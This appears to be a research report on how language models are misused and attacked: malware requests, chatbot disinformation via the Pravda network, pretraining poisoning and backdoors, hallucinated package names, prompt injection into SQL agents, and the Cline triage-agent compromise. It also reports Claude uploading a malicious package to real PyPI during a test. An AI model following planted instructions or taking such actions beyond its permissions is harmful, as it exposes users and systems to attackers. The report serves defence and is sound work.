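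The records also leave out anyone Anthropic failed to detect, and they may include several accounts opened by the same person. Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably favours busy users, which would raise the median of 16 techniques per account. The 832 accounts don't show how common malicious use is, because that would require the total numbers of bans and users.

Anthropic banned these accounts for breaking its written usage policy. Some users may also have defeated a technical safeguard, while others may have received code just by asking for it, because it looked harmless by itself. Only the first group would meet NIST's definition of misuse. Anthropic now automatically blocks some requests to its most capable models, including requests for ransomware development, and has a verification programme so that security professionals can continue work that might otherwise look suspicious.

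### Whether the same content is available elsewhere

People often object to blaming models because users could get the same content without them. Apps for making fake nude images have existed since about 2019. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch argues that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X extends far beyond Grok. If one chatbot refuses, a determined user can go to another tool.

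Grok made sexualized images of women much easier to produce and spread. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million such images in nine days. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since a video takes more work than a still image and the forum's material was probably more explicit. But people had to seek out the forum, while Grok posted its images on a major social network, often where victims and their acquaintances could see them.

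The drop after January 8 is also evidence against the objection. The number of public images fell significantly, whereas a subscription fee would have changed little if everyone making them had been determined. Some users may have moved to the app or website, where researchers could not count the images, so the total probably fell by less. But an image that stays in a private app does less harm than one Grok posts under the victim's own photograph.

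The objection is stronger for malware in one respect, because all 13,873 of Anthropic's observations matched techniques already in ATT&CK, so these users were mostly asking for help with known methods. However, a model can write and correct a program for someone who could not do so alone. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between users' technical sophistication and the rest of their risk score, so sophistication explains about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

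That is consistent with the model making up for missing skill, but it is fairly weak evidence. Claude graded the users' sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, and the rest of the score measures how concerning an account looked rather than what its owner achieved. A more direct test would be to give people of similar ability the same task, some with a model and some without, and compare how many in each group finish it.

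## False claims planted for other people's chatbots: the Pravda network

People who asked Grok for fake nudes or Claude for malware did so deliberately, but a propagandist who wants chatbots to spread a lie relies on unsuspecting users. They ask a question about the news, and the chatbot repeats a false claim that somebody else put online. The best-studied source of such claims is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for "truth".

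### What the network publishes

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes the sites as aggregators that translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources in bulk. *Don't ask ChatGPT* (Danshyna, 2025) reports that the French agency Viginum, which tracks foreign interference online, attributes the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has followed the network most closely. Its analysts Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) estimate in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day. Blachez (2026) reports in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* that the network had 370 sites by April 2026, 286 of them active.

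Hardly anyone seems to read the network's articles. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. That is one reason analysts think the operators are writing for machines. Another is that they work hard to rank well in searches. Viginum also found links to the sites systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles, according to the website Ridl. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

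This evidence is suggestive, but search optimization can also attract human readers, and Dougan had an obvious reason to boast. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Two routes into an answer

False claims can reach a chatbot quickly through retrieval. When a user asks about the news, the chatbot's software searches the web and adds text from some of the results to the model's context. A page can plant a false claim this way without an injected instruction, even if its site is brand new. In Blachez's test, Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, confirmed a false story that the German chancellor had bought a Boeing 747 to convert into a "doomsday plane". It cited a fake news outlet whose web address was one day old when the story appeared there.

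Planted claims can also reach a chatbot more slowly, through its training data. If a developer copies the page into a training dataset, the claim may appear much later in an answer with no link to the page, and deleting the page won't remove the claim from the model.

The simplest way to tell whether a false claim came from training data or web retrieval is to turn off web search and ask again. If the claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval. Dates also help, since training data cannot include a story that first appeared after the developer collected the data. Links in an answer suggest retrieval, but their absence doesn't rule it out. In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations.

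Researchers can test the training route directly by looking for memorized wording. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 20-word phrases typical of news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Given the first ten words, commercial models reproduced the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese-language web. A model is unlikely to produce ten exact words by chance, so this is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, though they may have come from other sites that had copied them.

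Retrieval has become more important as more chatbots search the web. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining answers, which presumably corrected the claim, rose from 51% to 65%, although NewsGuard presents the overall change as a decline in quality.

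### Why the audits disagree

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread since April 2022. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated 10 false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate. The quarterly audits are not limited to claims from the Pravda network, so the lower figure doesn't show that the network has become less effective.

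Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result in April 2025, when they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others warned that it was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

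Three of the questions concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had already debunked. Five came from NewsGuard, and the researchers wrote another five to match obscure Pravda stories. All 34 citations of Pravda came in response to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, meaning topics on which reliable sources are so scarce that a search finds mainly bad ones.

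Ten of the 13 questions were narrow, so obscurity can't explain why the overall rate of false answers was so much lower than NewsGuard's, though it does explain which questions drew the citations. Differences in how the questions were worded and the answers scored probably matter more. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of writing questions to evade safety filters, and of counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Their own 5% figure is also less precise than 416 answers might suggest, because those answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times.

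Later tests show the effect of the questions more clearly. Blachez asked Le Chat about ten false claims in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as a propagandist who wanted to publish it. NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard used only the first two kinds of question, on 15 claims and six chatbots, for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). GDI asked Claude and Mistral only about topics where it had already found a data void. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest test, in which software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

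| Test | Questions | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blachez, in English | Neutral | Repeating the claim | 10% |
| | Assuming the claim is true | Repeating the claim | 60% |
| | Asking for propaganda | Repeating the claim | 80% |
| NPR | Neutral, or assuming the claim is true | Anything short of a full correction | About 25% |
| GDI | About data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
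| Greene and Shapiro | Based on propaganda | Agreeing with the propaganda | Under 10% |

An overall failure rate is a weighted average, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃, where each r is the failure rate for one kind of question and each w is that kind's share of the test. Blachez gave the three kinds equal weight, so Le Chat's overall rate was 50%. If 90% of the questions had been neutral and 10% had assumed the claim was true, the same chatbot's overall rate would have been 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. These rates are rough because there were only ten questions of each kind, but the gap between 10% and 80% is too wide to be sampling error.

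The propagandist's requests test whether a chatbot will help with misuse. A chatbot that writes a fake news story on request hasn't deceived its user, who knows the story is fake. Only the other two kinds of question test whether planted claims reach people who don't expect them.

GDI's 70% needs similar care because it includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That is still about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. Mistral was also inconsistent when GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Some answers reported no evidence for the claim, and others stated it as fact.

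Greene and Shapiro's result is probably the best guide for someone with an ordinary question about Ukraine. The rate fell further when the questions did not come from propaganda themes, and models that gave the Kremlin's view cast doubt on it more than half the time. NPR's comparison with search engines is also reassuring, because the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the engines' first pages of links did, although the AI summaries above those links did worse.

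A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, since no reputable outlet will have covered it and at first the only pages about it will be false. Data voids and deliberate manipulation therefore need not be competing explanations, although Alyukov and colleagues treat them that way. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. This is a fair argument about the network's intentions, but it doesn't help a user who asks about the invented event. Their citation count is also weak evidence about false claims absorbed during training, which need not leave any links in an answer.

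### How many documents can poison a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training, or pretraining. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor meant to make the models write gibberish after a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise.

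Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of n tokens, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i.

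The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The larger models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. A 0.1% share of this model's data would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

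This result is worrying because almost anyone can put 250 documents online, but it doesn't show that 250 articles can make a model repeat a lie about Ukraine. Clean training data doesn't teach a model any particular response to a rare trigger, so it doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. But a false claim about a war has to compete with everything else in the training data on that subject. A propagandist also needs the claim to appear in answers to ordinary questions, which contain no trigger.

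Souly and colleagues note that they tested a narrow set of behaviours, and that more complex ones might need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

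### Planting preferences and opinions

The attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is closer to what a propagandist would want. It used comments planted in public discussions within the training data to make small models prefer one of two named things. An unpoisoned model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted one 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this by 3 percentage points, and 0.1% raised it by 18.6. Only 7.4 of those 18.6 points remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect.

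That suggests later training may protect larger models, but it doesn't always remove what an attacker planted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on a model with 4 billion parameters. Of its training data, 0.1% was poisoned text meant to make an agent misbehave after a trigger. Given 32 attempts at each test, the model showed the planted behaviour at least once in 0.2% of tests after pretraining, 22.5% after the next stage of training and 20% after the last. A developer who checked the model only after pretraining would have missed the problem, though these figures come from a single training run.

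The fixed number may not hold in every setting either. In experiments with gibberish and language switching, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far training has progressed.

The strongest evidence that training text can shift a model's political answers comes from Waight and colleagues. They further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, fewer than the Pravda network publishes in a day, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than those of the original model. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

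This was an easier task than the Pravda network faces. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, and the researchers could train it on a concentrated dose of the articles. They also measured how favourable its answers were, not whether it accepted a particular false claim. Waight and colleagues think state media's present influence on models is probably unintentional, but gives governments a reason to try to influence them deliberately.

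### Keeping planted text out

Developers can remove known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda network along with other sites under EU sanctions. GDI tried a similar approach to retrieval by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Without the block, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it for only one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show any effect.

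Blocking sites also misses copies of their content on other sites. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents in a large Chinese-language training dataset that closely matched state-coordinated news, and only 12% of them came from a known government or news site. Publishing reliable information may therefore be more useful than blocking propaganda, at least where reliable information is scarce. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers. Such articles also give chatbots better search results, but only after someone has noticed the false claim and checked it.

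## Invented software packages that attackers can register

Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker who notices can register a package under the invented name. The name alone is then a payload when the model outputs it. An attacker who targets programmers this way doesn't have to plant the falsehood, whereas the Pravda network has to publish its false claims before a chatbot can repeat them.

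### Packages and registries

A package is a bundle of code published for other programmers to use, for example to draw charts or read spreadsheets. Programmers get packages from a registry, a public collection in which each package has its own name. Python programmers mostly use PyPI and JavaScript programmers use npm. In July 2026, PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm had about 4.2 million, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). To install a package, a programmer types a short command containing its name, which downloads the package and any others it needs.

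Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Installing a package can run code that its author chose, so an attacker can use one to steal passwords and access keys from the computer.

A language model can't look up a package's name without a tool for doing so, and a likely sequence of tokens may not name a real package. For example, jscodeshift and react-codemod are real tools for updating JavaScript code, and a model apparently blended them into "react-codeshift", which did not exist. Models may also invent names when no obvious package does the job. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes a programmer who asked how to connect a JavaScript project to an uncommon database and received several made-up names.

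The mistake is nearly harmless if nobody has registered the name, because the installation fails with an error message and the programmer looks for something else. But if an attacker has registered it, the command installs the attacker's code, without the error message that would have revealed the mistake.

Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names, which is called typosquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for the version that exploits models' errors, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

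### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of invented packages, *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with three commercial GPT models and 13 open models. Half of the requests came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

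It is often impossible to tell from code alone which packages it needs, so the researchers collected names from installation commands in the output and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They compared the resulting 2.23 million names with lists of everything on PyPI and npm. About 440,000 names (19.7%) were missing from the lists, or 205,474 after removing duplicates. The average share of missing names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

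Few of the invented names were slight misspellings. Of the Python names, only 13.4% were within two single-character changes of a real name, and almost half were six or more changes away. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model recommended for the wrong language.

All 16 models are now old. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which produced 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek, the only open model, did about as well as the others.

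The two studies are hard to compare, so they are weak evidence that commercial models have barely improved since 2024. Churilov took names from installation commands and code, without asking the models to list packages. The requests had also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

The measured rate of invented package names also depends on how they are counted. Churilov first reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, then lowered them by about a fifth after checking every name against the live registries in November. Many of the names first counted as invented came from correct Python code, because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another.

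Small models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with under two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of their Python package names were invented.

### Why recurrence matters more than the error rate

An attacker needs an invented name that the model will later give to other users. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often names recur by taking 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeating each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

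An invented package name is useful to an attacker if the model repeats it to other users. Suppose 10,000 programmers ask for help with the same task, and each answer names one package. Model A invents a name in 20% of its answers, or 2,000 times, but never invents the same one twice. An attacker who asks it the same question and registers the invented name will trick nobody, because no one else will receive that name. Model B invents a name in only 2% of its answers, but it is always the same name, so an attacker who registers it can trick all 200 programmers who receive it.

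If invented name i appears in a share qᵢ of N answers, the model's error rate is the sum of all the qᵢ. But an attacker who registers name i can reach only Nqᵢ programmers, so the names the model invents most often matter most.

Spracklen and colleagues repeated requests word for word, which real programmers seldom do. Churilov's data are more informative here because each model received each request only once. The five models had 104 invented names in common. These made up under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all appearances of invented names. They appeared about 26 times each, compared with 1.7 times for the rest. A name that all five models invent must appear at least five times, but this explains less than half of the gap.

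An attacker could not register all 104 names. Four are in a section of npm that belongs to an organization, and PyPI prohibits some names. PyPI and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier, longer list that Churilov had sent them, and judged that outsiders could register 41 of its Python names and 12 of its JavaScript names.

### Reducing the errors

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. With retrieval, software searched a database built from 20,000 popular packages and added relevant suggestions to the request. With self-checking, the model judged whether its package names were valid and tried again if they weren't. With fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models further on earlier answers with the invented names removed.

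| Remedy | Invented names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify every name as valid. Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most but made the code worse. On a standard set of programming problems, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Retrieval looks more practical, since few programmers would accept a drop like DeepSeek's in exchange for fewer invented packages. In the 2026 test of eight models, retrieval cut the rate of invented packages for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%.

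Looking up each name in the registry seems simpler, and *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to check names while the model is still generating output. Such checks work well for names that nobody has registered, but once an attacker registers an invented name, it passes any check that only confirms the package exists. A list of trusted packages is safer, but somebody has to maintain it, and it may exclude useful new software.

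In its measurements, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ends, even if the registry now lists it. The model cannot have learned about such a package. An installer could likewise treat recent registration as a warning sign, although many legitimate packages are new.

### Names that researchers registered

The best-documented registrations are harmless ones by security researchers. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli, and he uploaded an empty package under that name. Durnas reports that the package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and that Alibaba had copied the mistaken installation command into one of its public projects.

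The react-codeshift case began by accident. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traces the name to a set of 47 "skills" that someone added to a public project in October 2025. Skills are text files containing task instructions for an agent. A language model had written all 47, apparently without human review, and at least two included instructions to run the nonexistent package.

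Other people copied the project, and by January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered the name, it appeared in 237 code repositories, including one with a Japanese translation. Most were direct copies of the original project, and none was a major repository.

Eriksen's empty package received about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. New npm packages usually get a burst of downloads from automated scanners and then none, so Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. This is plausible, but download counts don't show who downloaded the package, and the numbers are small. Eriksen found no victims. Aikido has now claimed 128 previously unpublished npm package names that appeared in documentation or code.

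### Names that carried malware

There is less evidence of real attacks. One example is unused-imports, a malicious npm package with a name similar to that of a genuine tool, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Durnas reports that it still had 233 downloads a week in early February. He suspects slopsquatting but says Aikido cannot prove what the attacker intended. A person could easily shorten the real name to unused-imports, just as a model could.

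About six months after the models produced the 2,282 invented names, Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of them, or about 1%. One package had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty or only reserved the name, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the study began, although the registries had removed it.

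Even these cases don't show that attackers were studying models' errors. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one character away from a real package, so an ordinary typosquatter might choose them too. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026, with no detectable effect on registrations. But the comparison was small and could have missed any increase smaller than a rise from 1% to about 10%.

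*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by the security company Sophos, describes an unusual case in which an AI model registered the malicious package itself. During a test by Anthropic, Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded it in about an hour. The name came from the test document rather than a model's mistake, but the case shows how quickly a new package can reach other people's computers.

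### Whether scarce harm is reassuring

Sceptics can fairly object that researchers have warned about this attack for years without finding a clear victim. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* called it purely theoretical and reported no confirmed cases. Attackers may have easier methods. Spracklen and colleagues cite a count of 245,000 malicious packages in public registries in 2023 alone, before the term "slopsquatting" existed.

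The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a victim who finds malware may never learn that a model suggested the package. More importantly, programmers increasingly use agents that can install packages themselves, so a person may never see the package name and question it.

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on an August 2026 study in which researchers scanned 6,214 websites of large companies and defence contractors for documentation written for AI models. On 120 sites, the documentation pointed to packages or web domains that nobody owned. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that would contact the researchers' server when run. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed from other large companies and startups.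 According to records of which programs had started the installations, agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes were involved.

This is strong evidence that agents install packages without adequate checks, but not that models invented the names. The documentation could also have been out of date, as TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* notes. Agents' own mistakes can lead them to download the wrong code too. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular code repositories, and that coding assistants then tried to fetch code from the wrong addresses.

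Agents might eventually invent fewer names than chatbots because they can search before they answer, which is why Churilov did not test them. But searching helps only if the documents are right, and agents got both react-codeshift and the companies' unowned names from documents.

Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, and restricting agents' permission to install software on their own. Asking a person to approve each installation is not enough if that person always says yes. The program that would have fetched react-codeshift asks for confirmation, but Eriksen expects most people, like most agents, to accept without checking.

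## Model output run as commands: database queries and the Cline release

A command to install an invented package does nothing until a programmer or an agent runs it. In many applications, nobody decides whether to run the model's output, because the developer has connected it directly to another program, such as a database, a web browser or a command shell.

Security specialists use the term "output handling" for the step between the model and the program that receives its output. Vassilev and colleagues list it among four common practices behind many attacks on language model applications. The others are putting the developer's instructions in the context, adding outside documents while the application runs, and building agents. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing on the output without checking it to giving users indirect access to the other program, because users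 can influence what the model writes. This failure came tenth in OWASP's 2026 ranking.

### From a question to a database query

A database stores information in tables, such as one with a row for each job advertisement and another with a row for each user. Programs read and change these tables with commands in a language called SQL. Most people don't know SQL, so developers use language models to translate ordinary questions into it.

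Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, built a small job website with a chatbot that answers questions by querying a database. If a user asks for the five best-paid jobs in London, LangChain, a toolkit for building applications that use language models, sends the question to a model along with a description of the database tables. The model writes an SQL query. LangChain runs the query and gives the resulting rows to the model, which writes an answer in English.

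An attacker gains the most when the query runs. The application sends the query from its own account, without the visitor's question or identity, so the database checks only what that account may do. On the test website, the account could read and change every table, so a visitor with no database login could get other people's phone numbers or delete the table of users. With LangChain's standard instructions, this took no skill because the model wrote whatever query the visitor requested.

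The researchers then added rules to the prompt forbidding the model to change data or show one user's information to another. The rules blocked some requests, but the researchers got around both. They also planted text in a job advertisement, which reached the model when another user asked about jobs. One planted text made the chatbot answer that there were no jobs. Another made it change a victim's email address in the database, which would let the attacker take over the victim's account.

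Pedro and colleagues tried seven attacks 30 times each with GPT-3.5. In an agent that could run several queries per question, six of them worked every time, and the one that hid the jobs worked 60% of the time. An attack that works 30 times out of 30 could still have a true success rate as low as about 90%, since 0.9³⁰ is roughly 4%. The results show that a rule in a prompt offers little protection against someone who can keep looking for wording that defeats it. They don't show how often a typical attempt succeeds, because the researchers chose these seven as examples from a larger number of attacks.

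The team repeated the attacks on six other models. GPT-4 resisted best, and it withstood the attack on the email address. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck repeating the change. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to their recognizing an attack. If they are right, a more capable model could have been easier to exploit in this respect.

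All seven models are now obsolete, so these success rates are mainly of historical interest. But tests of models that write database queries still largely assume unrestricted access, according to *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026). A model can therefore score well by writing a correct query for data that the user has no right to see.

Pedro and colleagues also tested four defences, using an online bookshop with about two million reviews.

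| Defence | What it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | Deleting or changing data | Negligible |
| Software that rewrites each query to cover only the user's own rows | Reading other people's data | 1.87 milliseconds on average |
| Putting the user's own data in the context beforehand, so the model needn't query for it | Reading other people's data | 0.7 milliseconds on average |
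| A second model that checks query results for planted instructions | Both attacks through planted text | 0.35 to 0.51 seconds |

The first two complement each other. A read-only account prevents damage, but in this design its permissions covered whole tables, so a chatbot that needed one user's row could read everyone's. Rewriting the query fixes this. If user 5 gets the model to write a query for every email address, the software replaces the table of users in that query with a smaller one that contains only user 5's row, so the query returns only one address. The user's number comes from their login, so nothing they type to the model can change it.

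The checking model is the weakest of the four because planted text might fool it too, and Pedro and colleagues treat it as a partial defence. But it was the only one that stopped planted text from hiding the jobs, because that attack needed no forbidden query.

### Code that runs outside the database

Vanna, a Python library that translates questions into SQL, had a more serious flaw in its feature for drawing charts. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the software company JFrog, explains that after Vanna ran a query, it prompted a model to write Python code for a chart of the results and immediately ran that code. The prompt included the user's question, so the user could influence the code. JFrog's researchers got past the library's instructions and made Vanna run Python commands of their choice.

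The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-5565 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates it to May 31, 2024, and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10. Charts were on by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. An application was therefore exposed if it passed outsiders' questions to Vanna and its developer had not turned charts off.

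A read-only database account would not have prevented this attack, because the chart code ran on the computer that hosted the application. JFrog recommends running such code in a sandbox, an environment with little access to anything else. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to using the library more securely.

A web browser can also execute a model's output, because web pages contain code as well as text. If a chat website inserts an answer into its page without precautions, the browser runs any code in the answer with the user's access to that site. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat website in which code in an answer could read the data that kept the user logged in. If a website stores the answer, for example in a support ticket, the code may run later in someone else's browser.

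Web developers solved this problem long before chatbots existed by encoding text from outsiders, which means replacing the characters that mark the start of code so that the browser displays them instead of acting on them. Encoding also works for text from a model. More generally, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that attacks through a model usually exploit a familiar flaw rather than one the model creates.

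Their experiment fits this view. They built a web application with an agent that could send requests to any web address, and tried five attacks with each of seven models. The models varied a great deal in susceptibility, although the software around them was the same. A developer can therefore lower the risk by choosing a less susceptible model, but the flaw in the application remains.

### How an attacker tampered with Cline

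The Cline incident of February 2026 began with a similar mistake and reached other people's computers. Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers can add to their code editor as an extension or install from npm as a command-line program. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a change.

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to read, sort and answer new issues. The agent used Claude and could run commands on a temporary computer that GitHub provided. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that each issue's title went straight into the agent's context, so any GitHub user could plant an instruction there. In tests on his own copy of the project, Claude carried out his planted instruction every time.

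The triage job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (files that jobs reuse to save time) with the job that built a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run commands in the triage job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code. The nightly job held the credentials for publishing Cline.

Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026. He tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks, received only an automatic ticket number, and published his findings on February 9. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the company removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong npm token (a kind of password for programs) and left the exposed one active.

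The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline, and he passed this on to the company. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked them all. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one.

On February 17, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the npm program. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated build system with a cryptographic record of their origin, but someone published this one by hand, without that record.

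Cline released a clean version about eight hours after the tampered one. Likhith counted roughly 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. The number of affected people may be lower, because automated systems also download packages. Cline's editor extension, which had about five million installs, was not part of the tampered release.

Cline and StepSecurity disagree about how serious this was. Cline calls the added software benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and reports that nobody took user data. StepSecurity calls it dangerous because OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to files and commands, and older versions had a severe flaw. Neither account shows that the attacker took control of anyone's computer. But the attacker could have published ordinary malware with the same token, so Cline's defences were not the reason the outcome was mild.

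The evidence for how the attack started is also incomplete. Khan found signs in Cline's build records that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3. He could not tell whether they had got in through the triage agent, though he considers it the most obvious route. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have stolen the token that way, but it does not identify an issue that was used to do so. The attacker certainly used the exposed token, and the attack most likely began with a planted instruction.

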